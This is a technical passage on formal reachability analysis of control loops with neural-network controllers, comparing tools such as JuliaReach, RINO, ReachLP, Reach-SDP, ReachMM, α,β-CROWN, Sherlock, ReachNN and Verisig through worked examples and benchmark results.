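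Taylor models have a similar weakness. A rotation turns the polynomial part exactly, but the error interval is a box. Neumaier shows that the box's half-widths grow at least as fast as repeated multiplication by |A|, which is a factor of √2 per step for the 45-degree turn. In a second example, the matrix A has eigenvalues 2 and ½, so the distance between two states roughly doubles at each step, but the error interval grows by a factor of 10. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ therefore reaches 1 after 16 steps.

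Neumaier therefore rejects the claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping, though they reduce the part that comes from bending a set. On an asteroid's orbit, a Taylor-model program by Kyoko Makino overestimated about 1,000 times less per revolution than AWA but took about 60 times as long to run. The program also used shrink wrapping, which enlarges the box of initial states just enough to absorb the error interval and then resets the interval to zero. Neumaier notes that the first use of shrink wrapping destroys the record of how the current state depends on the initial one.

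### What a conversion throws away

Closed-loop analysis has another source of error when the plant and controller analyses represent sets differently. Many tools for differential equations use Taylor models, and many network tools use zonotopes. Exact conversion between the two is usually impossible. A Taylor model can describe a curved set, which a zonotope can only approximate because its faces are flat. Converting the other way also loses precision, because a Taylor model has a fixed number of variables, too few to assign one to each generator vector of a large zonotope.

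The simplest handover is to enclose the Taylor model in a box and pass the box to the network tool. If the analysis also restarts the plant from that box, it loses every relation between the coordinates. Schilling and colleagues warn that the error would quickly explode if this happened in every control cycle.

Conversion also feeds the wrapping effect, because any terms that it moves into the error interval then grow in the way that Neumaier describes.

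### The JuliaReach algorithm

Schilling and colleagues designed an algorithm that limits these losses and implemented it in JuliaReach, a toolbox for reachability analysis. The algorithm mainly uses structured zonotopes. A structured zonotope is the sum of an upright box and a zonotope with as many vectors as there are dimensions. It converts exactly to a Taylor model, in which the zonotope becomes a linear polynomial and the box becomes the error interval.

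In each control cycle the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. It evaluates the previous cycle's flowpipe at the sampling instant, which gives a Taylor model of the current state.
2. It converts a copy of this Taylor model to a structured zonotope. The constant and linear terms carry over exactly. Interval arithmetic bounds the higher-order terms, and these bounds, together with the old error interval, form the box.
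3. It passes the zonotope through the network layer by layer. The weights and biases act on it exactly, but the activation functions require an overapproximation. The result is a zonotope that contains every possible command.
4. It reduces this zonotope to a structured one, which adds some further error, and converts it exactly to a Taylor model of the commands.
5. It joins the Taylor model of the commands to the original Taylor model of the state from step 1, and the plant tool computes the flowpipe for the next period.

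In an example from the paper, the state's two coordinates are

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 and 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2,

with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Each squared term ranges over [0, 0.6], so it moves the centre by 0.3 and adds a box of half-width 0.3. The zonotope has its centre at (2, 1.5), the vectors (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8), and the box. The smallest upright box around the whole zonotope has a 39% larger area.

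Step 5 preserves the most information. It never rebuilds the state's Taylor model from the zonotope, so the model keeps its squared terms and the relations between the state's coordinates. Only the network uses the coarser zonotope as input. The zonotope of commands also keeps some of the relations between several commands, which a box would discard.

However, the link between state and command is lost. The algorithm accepts any network tool that returns a zonotope containing all the outputs, and such a zonotope does not record which output belongs to which state. The commands therefore need their own variables, so the controller and plant are still analysed separately, though with much better shapes than boxes. The previous section's argument about unstable plants applies here too, and the remaining way to tighten the result is to split the initial set.

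### Results with JuliaReach

Schilling and colleagues don't report a run of their algorithm with the crude conversion, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the careful one contributes. The closest comparison is with NNV, a tool that combines CORA with a separate network analysis, treating each as a black box and passing sets between them. Both tools analysed a unicycle, a wheeled vehicle with four state variables and two commands, steered by a network with 500 neurons. The task was to prove that it reaches a small target region within 10 seconds, or 50 control cycles. NNV's sets lost precision quickly, and it ran out of memory before the end. NNV also differs in how it analyses the plant and the network, so the conversion may not be the only cause.

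The unicycle enters its target only at the last moment, which leaves little room for overestimation. From the full initial set, JuliaReach proved the target condition for three of the four state variables and narrowly failed to prove it for the fourth. It completed the proof in 93 seconds after the initial set was split into 24 boxes. Sherlock's polynomial method, which keeps the command as a function of the state, needed no splitting but took 526 seconds, partly because it has to analyse each command separately.

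On TORA, JuliaReach had to split heavily and took 2,040 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for Sherlock. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to the zonotope method's coarse results for networks. The lost link is probably another reason, because without splitting, a separately computed set for TORA can never have a smaller volume than the initial set.

JuliaReach did better than Sherlock on plants with several commands. For a double pendulum with two commands, it covered all 20 control cycles in 4 seconds, while Sherlock's sets diverged after the first cycle. Splitting each dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces only delayed the divergence to the seventh cycle. For an airplane model with 12 state variables and six commands, JuliaReach took 29 seconds, while Sherlock diverged after ten of the 20 cycles. Schilling and colleagues had modified the controllers in these comparisons to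 suit Sherlock. With the original controllers, JuliaReach was the first tool to solve every benchmark problem in the 2021 edition of an annual competition for such systems. Carefully chosen set shapes can evidently limit error growth over 20 to 50 cycles, even when the analysis doesn't keep the link between state and command.

### One representation for the network and the plant

No conversion is needed if both parts use the same kind of set. *RINO* (Goubault and Putot, 2022) uses affine forms, the arithmetic counterpart of zonotopes, for both. The state is a centre plus weighted terms, and the network's commands contain the same weights. In the one-variable example with a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.6, the state 0.1e gives the command −0.06e. The plant update then gives 0.11e − 0.06e = 0.05e. This is joint analysis because the state and the command share the weight e.

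For real networks, RINO evaluates each layer's weights and biases exactly and treats the activation functions as formulas built from the exponential function. Every nonlinear operation adds a new, independent error term. The tool then inserts the network into the plant's differential equation and expands the solution as a Taylor series in time, with affine forms as coefficients. It also bounds how the solution changes with the initial state. These bounds include the network's derivatives, so the controller's corrections can offset the plant's motion.

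Goubault and Putot tested their tool, RINO, on a version of TORA with a 60-neuron network over 50 control steps. The ranges of the four state variables started with widths of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, and the computed outer ranges ended with widths of about 0.026, 0.028, 0.029 and 0.026. The calculation took 1.6 seconds. RINO also computes inner ranges, which contain only values that the loop can reach. For the first variable, the inner range is about half as wide as the outer one, so the outer range is at most about twice as wide as the true one.

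A shared representation does not remove the errors from enclosing nonlinear operations. On most benchmarks, shortening RINO's integration step from 0.05 to 0.01 hardly changed the final widths. On one plant with two state variables, the shorter step doubled the width of the first variable's range and quadrupled that of the second. Goubault and Putot explain that smaller steps improve the Taylor series but require the tool to enclose sets more often.

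They did not run RINO against JuliaReach, because JuliaReach combines several tools and its running times are hard to compare. The benchmarks also differ, since RINO only accepts smooth activation functions and the JuliaReach experiments all used ReLUs. Neither group has therefore measured how much a shared representation gains over a careful conversion.

| Source of growth | What the calculation discards | What removes or reduces it |
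|---|---|---|
| Bounding the controller's outputs separately | Which state triggers which command | Expressing the command in terms of the state |
| Enclosing each set in a simple shape | Relations between state variables | Boxes that turn with the set, zonotopes with many vectors, or several steps in one calculation |
| Converting sets between tools | Variables that both descriptions could have shared | Keeping the original description of the state, or using one representation for both parts |

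## Joint analysis with linear bounds on the controller

The simplest way to keep the link between state and command is to bound the controller's output above and below by linear functions of the state. The plant analysis can add these functions to the plant's linear terms before computing any numbers, so the controller's corrections can cancel part of the plant's motion. The bounds are approximate and add a small error at each step, but under some conditions these errors do not accumulate.

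### Bounding a network by linear functions

Affine bounds on a controller N over a set X consist of two matrices and two vectors such that

C_L x + d_L ≤ N(x) ≤ C_U x + d_U for every x in X.

An output range is the special case in which both matrices are zero.

The usual way to compute these bounds is CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang, Weng and others introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). They originally designed it to certify how far an input can change before the network's answer might change.

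CROWN first replaces each neuron's activation function with two straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU neuron lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron's output is exactly z, and if u ≤ 0, it is exactly 0, so these cases cause no error. If z can take either sign, the output lies between

αz and u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its kink. For smooth functions such as tanh, the lines are tangents and chords of the curve.

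The algorithm then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of the inputs to those neurons, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons. The algorithm repeats the substitution until only x remains.

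The lines depend on the ranges [l, u], so the algorithm needs these first. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly, but running CROWN on each earlier neuron as if it were the output gives tighter ranges. Jafarpour and colleagues give CROWN's computational complexity as order k²M³ for k layers of M neurons.

The two-neuron controller N(x) = ½ max(−x, 0) − ½ max(x, 0) from the first section is small enough to work through by hand. If x lies in [−1, 1], so do both neurons' inputs, and each ReLU lies between αz and (z + 1)/2. The first neuron has a positive weight and the input −x, and the second has a negative weight and the input x. The upper bound is therefore

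N(x) ≤ ½ · (1 − x)/2 − ½ · αx = −(¼ + α/2)x + ¼.

The lower bound is the same except that its constant term is −¼. The network's true output is −x/2. CROWN does not find this exactly, because it relaxes the two neurons independently.

### Substituting before computing numbers

The plant in this example is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Adding x to both bounds shows that the next state lies within ¼ of (¾ − α/2)x. Only now does the analysis insert the range of x:

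| α | Bounds on N(x) | Output range implied by the bounds | Next set under joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x/4 ± ¼ | [−½, ½] | [−1, 1] |
| ½ | −x/2 ± ¼ | [−¾, ¾] | [−¾, ¾] |
| 1 | −3x/4 ± ¼ | [−1, 1] | [−½, ½] |

Joint analysis does better than separate analysis for every α, since separate analysis computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next set even with the exact output range. With α = 1, joint analysis finds the true next set, [−½, ½], although the implied output range is twice as wide as the true one. With α = 0, the implied output range is exact, but the next set is the worst of the three. The bounds that best describe a network in isolation may therefore not be the best for the closed loop.

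The same substitution works for any linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the rows of A and B that determine the state variable xᵢ. For an upper bound on its next value, the analysis uses the upper bound on each command that has a positive coefficient in bᵢ, and the lower bound on each command that has a negative one. If C\* and d\* collect the chosen bounds, then

xᵢ(t+1) ≤ (aᵢ + bᵢC\*) x(t) + bᵢd\*.

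The state now occurs only once, which removes the dependency problem. If x(t) lies in a box with half-widths r, the state-dependent term differs from its value at the centre by at most |aᵢ + bᵢC\*| r.

### Why the errors need not accumulate

Return to the one-variable loop x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), and suppose that the controller's output is always within ε of −kx. The next state is (a − bk)x plus an error of at most |b|ε, so the radius of the computed set follows

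r(t+1) = |a − bk| · r(t) + |b|ε.

If |a − bk| is below 1, the radius settles at |b|ε/(1 − |a − bk|). For the earlier values a = 1.1, b = 1 and k = 0.6, this limit is 2ε. Each step adds a new error of ε but halves the earlier ones, and the sum ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … never exceeds 2ε.

With ε = 0.01 and a starting radius of 0.1, the radii are:

| Step | Joint analysis | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|
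| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.0201 | 23.0 |

The limit of 2ε is the best possible if we know only that the controller stays within ε of −kx. A controller that outputs −0.6x + ε would bring the plant to rest at exactly 2ε.

With several state variables, the half-widths of the boxes follow r(t+1) = |A + BK| r(t) + |B|ε, where ε is now a vector with one entry per command. They settle only if every eigenvalue of |A + BK| has a magnitude below 1, which a stable closed loop does not guarantee. The double integrator in the earlier sections had an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so old errors persist and new ones add to them.

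The error ε also depends on the size of the set. If a ReLU network's kink stays inside a shrinking set, as in the two-neuron example, ε shrinks in proportion to the radius r. With α = ½, ε equals r/4, so the radius is multiplied by ½ + ¼ = ¾ at each step and still tends to zero.

For smooth activation functions, the gap between the lines shrinks roughly with the square of the radius. If ε = qr², the one-variable loop gives r(t+1) = 0.5r + qr², so the radius shrinks only if it starts below 1/(2q). Above that threshold, each wider set loosens the bounds, which widens the next set further. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces can therefore make a diverging calculation converge. Under separate analysis, by contrast, halving the initial radius delayed the growth by only 1.3 steps.

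### ReachLP and Reach-SDP

ReachLP applies this method to linear plants. Everett, Habibi and How introduced ReachLP in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), and Everett and colleagues extended it in a journal article later that year.

ReachLP also allows for bounded noise in the sensors and the plant. At each time step it does the following:

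1. It computes every measurement that the network could receive from the current set, including sensor noise.
2. It runs CROWN over those measurements to get affine bounds on the commands.
3. For each face of the next set, it chooses the upper or lower bound on each command by the sign rule above and substitutes it into the plant.
4. It maximises the resulting linear function over the current set and adds the worst possible noise.

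The last step is a linear program (LP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If the current set is a box, the solution can be calculated directly from the half-widths, and the journal version does this instead of running a solver. The user can also choose a polytope with more faces than a box, which makes the sets tighter but increases the running time in proportion to the number of faces.

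Real actuators have limits, so a command outside [u_min, u_max] has to be cut off at the nearest limit. This is a nonlinear operation, but two extra ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

u_max − max(u_max − u_min − max(u − u_min, 0), 0).

ReachLP can therefore treat the actuator's limits as additional ReLU layers of the network. CROWN must relax these ReLUs too, which can add error. The lower line for each of these two neurons needs a slope of zero, since otherwise the bounds could exceed the limits.

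ReachLP was designed as a faster alternative to Reach-SDP (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which was developed for linear plants whose matrices may vary over time. Reach-SDP describes each activation function by quadratic constraints instead of two lines. For example, the output h of a ReLU with input z satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The method combines the constraints for all neurons with the plant's equation and bounds the next state by semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation over matrices. Like ReachLP, it analyses the controller and plant jointly, but it is usually tighter and much slower.

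Everett and colleagues compared the methods on the double integrator. The controller was a small ReLU network trained on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead. They measured error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1. The journal article gives these results:

| Method | Type of analysis | Time (seconds) | Error |
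|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Separate | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | Separate | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| ReachLP | Joint | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| ReachLP, initial set split into 16 | Joint | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Joint | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | Joint | 670.26 | 12 |

CL-CROWN and ReachLP both use CROWN to bound the network, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of separation. ReachLP substitutes the bounds into the plant, which reduces the error by a factor of about 400 and takes no extra time. CL-SG-IBP, which combines interval arithmetic with guidance from simulations, still has 44 times ReachLP's error.

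ReachLP ran about 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP here, but its error was almost eight times as large. Some of the time saved can be used to split the initial set. With 16 pieces, ReachLP had about one sixth of the error of Reach-SDP without splitting and was still 160 times faster. Reach-SDP with splitting was the most accurate method in the table, but it took 11 minutes for a plant with two state variables.

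In the conference paper, which reports different absolute errors, splitting made the two methods almost equally accurate. ReachLP had an error of 19.87 and took 9.9 seconds, while Reach-SDP had an error of 19.35 and took 347 seconds. Everett and colleagues also tested whether each method could prove that the plant reaches a goal region within five steps while avoiding another region. All of them succeeded except ReachLP without splitting, so the fastest method's bounds can be too loose to prove such a property.

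ReachLP's speed advantage over Reach-SDP grows with network depth. With ten hidden layers of five neurons each, ReachLP took less than 0.75 seconds, hardly more than with one layer, while Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, ReachLP computed reachable sets for 12 steps in 4.9 seconds, with or without noise.

These errors are still large. An error of 1,590 in area means that the computed set is about 40 times as wide as the simulated states in each direction, and an error of 34 means it is about six times as wide. The simulated states may not fill the true reachable set, so the real factors could be somewhat smaller. All the methods also became less accurate with each time step, and the conference paper lists this accumulation of error as an open question.

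Wrapping probably explains part of it. Near the target, the conventional controller that the network imitates should behave like a linear controller with gains of about K = [−0.43 −1.03]. These gains are close to those in the earlier double-integrator example. Here too, boxes would not shrink along with the true set, even with perfect bounds on the network.

### Tracking the bounds in continuous time

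ReachLP works in discrete time and mainly for linear plants. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses CROWN's bounds on the controller for plants described by nonlinear differential equations. It represents a box of states by the lower and upper bounds on each of the n state variables, and constructs a system of differential equations for these 2n bounds, called an embedding system. Simulating the embedding system once gives a box for every point in time.

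The equations follow from how a trajectory can leave a box. It can cross the upper bound on xᵢ only from the face where xᵢ equals that bound, so the bound's rate of change must be at least the largest value of dxᵢ/dt on that face. Likewise, the lower bound's rate of change must be at most the smallest value of dxᵢ/dt on the opposite face.

Jafarpour and colleagues distinguish two methods for bounding dxᵢ/dt on a face when the controller is a network. The interconnection method is the edge-by-edge compromise described earlier, with one output range for each face. The interaction method substitutes affine bounds on the network into the plant before bounding dxᵢ/dt, as ReachLP does. Jafarpour and colleagues show that, for linear plants, this method gives the same bounds as ReachLP's formula for boxes.

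Their two-variable example, where the aim was to find a box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ that no trajectory can leave, shows what each method retains. The first equation, dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, requires ξ₁/ξ₂ ≥ ½ under every method. The differences come from the second, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, on the edge where x₂ = ξ₂:

| Method | Upper bound on dx₂/dt on the edge | Ratios ξ₁/ξ₂ certified | Eventual growth rate of the boxes |
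|---|---|---|---|
| One output range for the whole box | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | None | +2 |
| Interconnection | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | ½ to 5/4 | −1 |
| Interaction | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | ½ to 5/2 | −1.44 |

The box is certified if the bound in the second column is zero or negative. Using one output range for the whole box fails, as before, because it bounds the controller's term −3x₂ by +3ξ₂. The interconnection method fixes x₂ at ξ₂ on the edge, so this term and the plant's −2x₂ add up to −5ξ₂. But it still bounds the plant's x₁ and the controller's −3x₁ separately, which gives ξ₁ + 3ξ₁ = 4ξ₁. The interaction method first combines them into −2x₁, which is at most 2ξ₁.

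The last column gives the rate λ at which the boxes change over time, with their size eventually proportional to exp(λt). With one output range the boxes grow, although the real system shrinks with λ = −3. With the interconnection method the boxes shrink with λ = −1, the same rate as the plant with the controller switched off. The method therefore proves stability but misses the speed-up that the controller was meant to provide. The interaction method captures some of that speed-up and misses the rest because its sets are boxes.

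For a nonlinear plant, which has no fixed matrices A and B, the interaction method computes ranges for the partial derivatives of dx/dt with respect to each state variable and each command. It starts from the exact value of the plant's equation at one corner of the box and bounds the change from there to any other point. Each state variable moves in a known direction from a corner, which determines which end of each derivative's range to use. After the method inserts the affine bounds on the controller, the coefficient of the state has the form J_x + J_u C, where J_x and J_u are bounds on the derivatives. The cancellation happens in this sum, which is the counterpart of A + BC\*.

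The wider the derivative ranges, the less can cancel. This is why the interaction method lost accuracy over longer horizons in the bicycle test described earlier. The more careful version of the method moves the variables away from the corner one at a time, which narrows the ranges. Another option is to intersect the boxes from the two methods, since the true state lies in both.

The interaction method also assumes that the command follows the state continuously. When a digital controller holds each command until the next update, the command depends on an earlier state, so the method needs an extra error bound for the difference. The interconnection method is easier to adapt to this case.

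### How the embedding methods perform

Jafarpour and colleagues implemented both methods in the ReachMM toolbox and compared it with ReachLP on the discrete-time double integrator at two levels of effort. At the lower level, ReachMM computed a final set with an area of 0.062 in 0.10 seconds, while ReachLP, with the initial set divided into four pieces, took 0.21 seconds and computed one with an area of 0.15. At the higher level, the areas were nearly equal, 0.0099 for ReachMM and 0.010 for ReachLP, but ReachMM took 1.8 seconds and ReachLP took 3.1. The two tools use equivalent bounds for linear plants, so ReachMM's advantage must come mostly from its implementation and from splitting sets adaptively during the run, whereas this version of ReachLP divides the initial set into a uniform grid.

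ReachMM had mixed results against JuliaReach and POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, on three nonlinear competition benchmarks. On adaptive cruise control, it took 0.40 seconds, compared with 1.4 for POLAR and 0.26 for JuliaReach. On spacecraft docking, it took 0.24 seconds, compared with 43.7 for POLAR. ReachMM used the interconnection method on both of these benchmarks, so some problems don't need the full cancellation.

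TORA was harder, and ReachMM had to intersect the results of both methods and track two additional variables, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, whose bounds cut off corners of the box. It took 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 for POLAR and 0.69 for JuliaReach. ReachMM could not verify the remaining benchmarks in the competition, which Jafarpour and colleagues attribute to long time horizons and the build-up of excess in the sets.

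The strength of the approach is its speed on large plants. In another test, a network steers the first vehicle of a platoon and each of the others follows the one ahead using a simple control rule. Each vehicle adds four state variables. The running times in seconds were:

| State variables | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
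| 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | Failed |
| 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | Failed |

The interaction method's sets were tighter than the interconnection method's but took up to 19 times as long to compute. The runs with POLAR and JuliaReach left out the disturbances and the limit on acceleration, which if anything made the analysis easier. Only the plant grows in this test, so the results don't show how well the methods scale to larger controllers.

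### Plant and controller as one computation graph

ReachLP and ReachMM each use a formula to substitute the controller's bounds into the plant. Li and colleagues leave this step to the network verifier. Their tutorial on α,β-CROWN represents the closed-loop map g(x) = f(x, N(x)) as a computation graph whose nodes are simple operations such as additions, products and ReLUs. The user writes the plant and the controller as ordinary code for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the verifier bounds the next state as if it were the output of one large network.

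The verifier starts at the next state with a coefficient of 1 and moves backwards, replacing each operation with its linear bounds. When several paths lead back to the same node, it adds their coefficients before continuing. In the two-neuron example with α = ½, the coefficient of x is 1 from the direct path and −½ from the path through the network, which add to ½. The cancellation that ReachLP builds into its formula therefore happens automatically.

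Nonlinear operations in the plant need linear bounds too. The verifier supports sines, quotients, exponentials and many others. For a product yz with y in [l_y, u_y] and z in [l_z, u_z], one valid pair of bounds is

l_z y + l_y z − l_y l_z ≤ yz ≤ l_z y + u_y z − u_y l_z.

The earlier example x(10 − x), with x in [3, 5], shows the benefit of continuing back to the input. Here y = x lies in [3, 5] and z = 10 − x lies in [5, 7], so the product yz has lower bound 5y + 3z − 15 and upper bound 5y + 5z − 25. Substituting x turns these into 2x + 15 and 25, which gives the exact range, [21, 25], whereas interval arithmetic gave [15, 35]. Linear bounds aren't always exact, but they retain the fact that z falls as y rises.

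Treating the loop as one graph also helps with choosing the slope α of each ReLU's lower line, which the verifier can adjust to tighten a bound (hence the α in its name). In the two-neuron example, the best slope is 0 when the output is the command, as in a separate analysis, but 1 when the output is the next state, where it gives the true next set.

When the bounds are still too loose, α,β-CROWN uses branch-and-bound. It splits the box of states in two, bounds each half again, and repeats this for any part where the result is inconclusive. It can split the longest side, or the side i with the largest |cᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where cᵢ is the coefficient of xᵢ in the current linear bound and [lᵢ, uᵢ] is its range. The second rule favours variables that strongly affect the result. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. The same procedure can check other inequalities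 over a region, including Lyapunov conditions for stability.

The tutorial's basic reachability procedure computes a box around the next states and uses it as the input for the following step. Splitting can bring each box close to the tightest one possible, but even the tightest boxes kept growing for the double integrator with halved gains. Preventing that growth requires either a more detailed description of the sets than boxes provide or a graph that contains several time steps.

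## Joint analysis with polynomial models of the controller

Taylor models, unlike boxes, record how the current state depends on the initial state. If the analysis writes the state and the command as polynomials in the initial state, their terms can cancel in the plant's equations, including nonlinear terms that affine bounds omit. The analysis then treats only the error interval of the controller's model as a free input. The published methods differ mainly in how they build the polynomial and how they treat its error.

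### How the polynomial passes through the plant

Dutta and colleagues carry out these steps in each control period:

1. Take the Taylor model of the current state, whose variables are the coordinates of the initial state.
2. Find a polynomial q and an error interval J such that N(x) lies in q(x) + J for every x in the current set.
3. Insert the state's Taylor model into q and add J. The result is a Taylor model of the command in the same variables as the state.
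4. Pass both Taylor models to Flow\*, which integrates the plant's equations over the control period.

Flow\* needs no information about the network. A common technique is to treat the held command as an extra state variable with du/dt = 0 and the Taylor model from step 3 as its starting value. In TORA, for example, the integrator combines x₄ with the command's term −2.1x₄ and obtains (1 − 2.1s)x₄ after s time units.

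The error intervals don't cancel in this way. The earlier one-variable plant, x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), shows this when the controller's output always stays within 0.01 of −0.6x. The initial state is 0.1e, with e in [−1, 1]. The first command is −0.06e ± 0.01, so the next state is 0.05e ± 0.01. In the second step, the plant's own term contributes 0.055e ± 0.011 and the command contributes −0.03e ± 0.016. Their sum is 0.025e ± 0.027.

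Part of that last error is unnecessary. The ±0.011 from the plant and ±0.006 of the command's error come from the same earlier uncertainty, and with the correct signs they would combine to ±0.005. But an error interval has no variable attached to it, so plain Taylor-model arithmetic adds them to ±0.017. The polynomial part therefore shrinks by the joint factor of 0.5 per step, while old errors grow by the separate factor of 1.7:

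| Step | Polynomial part | Error interval | Total radius | Joint analysis with affine bounds | Separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.04 | 0.316 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.189 | 0.192 | 0.0225 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 0.0201 | 23.0 |

Affine bounds do better here because each step starts from a box that includes the earlier errors, and the controller's correction applies to everything in the box. With one state variable, the box also causes no wrapping.

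Taylor models can still work well if the model of the controller is accurate. If that model's error were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the error interval would be only 0.029 after ten steps. The alternative is to give the error intervals their own variables, at least for part of the calculation. Shrink wrapping, symbolic remainders and polynomial zonotopes all do this in some form.

### Fitting a polynomial to the whole network

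To build q, Dutta and colleagues sample states from the current set, evaluate the network at each one, and fit a polynomial by least squares. They first fit a linear function, then fit quadratic terms to the remaining error, and continue until the largest error at the samples is small enough. A penalty on large coefficients keeps the later error calculation manageable. They used polynomials of degree 2 in all their tests.

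The polynomial may fit the network well at the sampled states but differ from it between them, so the method also needs a guaranteed bound on the difference. Computing the largest difference directly is an optimisation problem with integer variables and nonlinear terms, and it is too large for current solvers even when the network is tiny. Dutta and colleagues therefore split the calculation into two parts.

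The method first replaces the polynomial with a piecewise linear function. The algorithm picks a state, takes the polynomial's tangent there, and enlarges a box around the state in small increments. It stops enlarging the box when it can no longer confirm, using affine arithmetic, that the tangent stays within a chosen tolerance of the polynomial. It then repeats the process from a state outside the existing boxes until the boxes cover the whole region.

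Bounding the difference between the network and this piecewise linear function is a mixed-integer linear program. Its binary variables indicate whether each ReLU's input is above or below zero and which linear piece applies. Sherlock solves this program, and adding the tolerance from the first part to the resulting bound gives J.

For TORA, the polynomial fitted earlier stays within 0.0178 of the network's output on the initial box, which has sides of 0.1. The quadratic terms have coefficients of at most 0.00071 and together contribute only about 0.001 on this box, so the network is almost linear there and the polynomial has little advantage over an affine function. The linear terms make the command vary by 0.43 across the box, and the error interval is 0.036 wide, so only about 8% of the command's computed range enters the plant as free uncertainty.

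After 0.1 time units, the computed range of x₄ has widened from 0.10 to 0.11. Treating the entire command as free would have widened it to about 0.147. The error bound starts at 0.0178 but reaches 0.068 over the 20 control steps.

The slowest step varies by benchmark. Bounding the error with Sherlock took 80% of the running time on TORA, and 93% on a plant with three state variables and a network of 500 neurons in two layers. On the unicycle, whose network has 500 neurons in a single layer, Flow\* took 98%. Fitting the polynomial and dividing it into linear pieces took at most 9% on any of the ten benchmarks.

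In the worst case, the time to solve the mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of neurons whose input can be positive or negative. The number of linear pieces could also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. To prevent this, the method splits the polynomial into a sum of smaller ones, each with no more variables than its degree, and approximates each one separately. This helped Dutta and colleagues apply the method to a quadrotor model with 17 state variables, starting from a box of initial states at most 0.01 wide. Larger initial sets require a higher-degree polynomial or a larger error interval. The implementation handles only ReLU networks, and each command needs its own polynomial.

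### Bernstein polynomials in ReachNN

ReachNN also approximates the whole network by a polynomial, but it works for any network with a known Lipschitz constant, including networks that mix ReLU and tanh neurons. For one variable in [0, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ N(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factors that multiply the network's values add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of those values at d + 1 evenly spaced points, with most weight on the points near x. With n variables, the points form a grid of (d + 1)ⁿ states. The construction needs no derivatives, so kinks cause no difficulty.

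Huang and colleagues give two bounds on the error. The first follows directly from the theory of Bernstein polynomials. If L is the network's Lipschitz constant and the state lies in a box with n sides of length w, the error is at most

(L/2) · w · √(n/d).

This bound is easy to compute but loose. With two state variables and degree 3, it is about 0.41Lw, which makes the error interval 0.82Lw wide. The Lipschitz constant already limits the width of the output range to 1.41Lw, so more than half of that width could remain as free uncertainty. Halving the bound requires four times the degree.

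The second bound comes from sampling. The algorithm divides each side of the box into p parts and compares the network and the polynomial at the centre of each small box. The error anywhere in the region is at most the largest difference found, plus L·w·√n/p for the states between the centres. As p grows, this bound approaches the true error.

The method is slow because it needs pⁿ samples. Suppose that L = 1 and w = 0.1, and that the extra term should be at most 0.001. With two state variables, p is 142 and the algorithm needs about 20,000 samples. With four, p is 200 and it needs 1.6 billion. The samples are independent, so the algorithm can evaluate them in parallel. The number of samples also grows with L, which ReachNN calculates by multiplying together one constant per layer. This product can greatly exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant, which further increases the number of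 samples.

Huang and colleagues tested a network with ReLU and tanh neurons on a plant with two state variables. When the analysis used only the network's output ranges, the computed sets of states became too large after about 25 steps. With a controller error of 0.015, ReachNN covered all 35 steps and proved that the plant reaches its goal. This took 589 seconds, although the network had only two hidden layers of 20 neurons each.

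### From differential equations to layer-by-layer Taylor models

The methods above evaluate the network at many points to construct the polynomial. *Verisig* (2018) instead uses the fact that the sigmoid σ solves a quadratic differential equation. For a neuron with input z, define y(s) = σ(sz), where s is an artificial time. Then

dy/ds = z·y(1 − y), with y(0) = ½ and y(1) = σ(z).

Integrating this equation from s = 0 to s = 1 therefore computes the neuron's output. Flow\* does this for each layer in turn while the plant's variables stay constant, and the plant then evolves for one control period. A similar equation works for tanh, but not for the ReLU.

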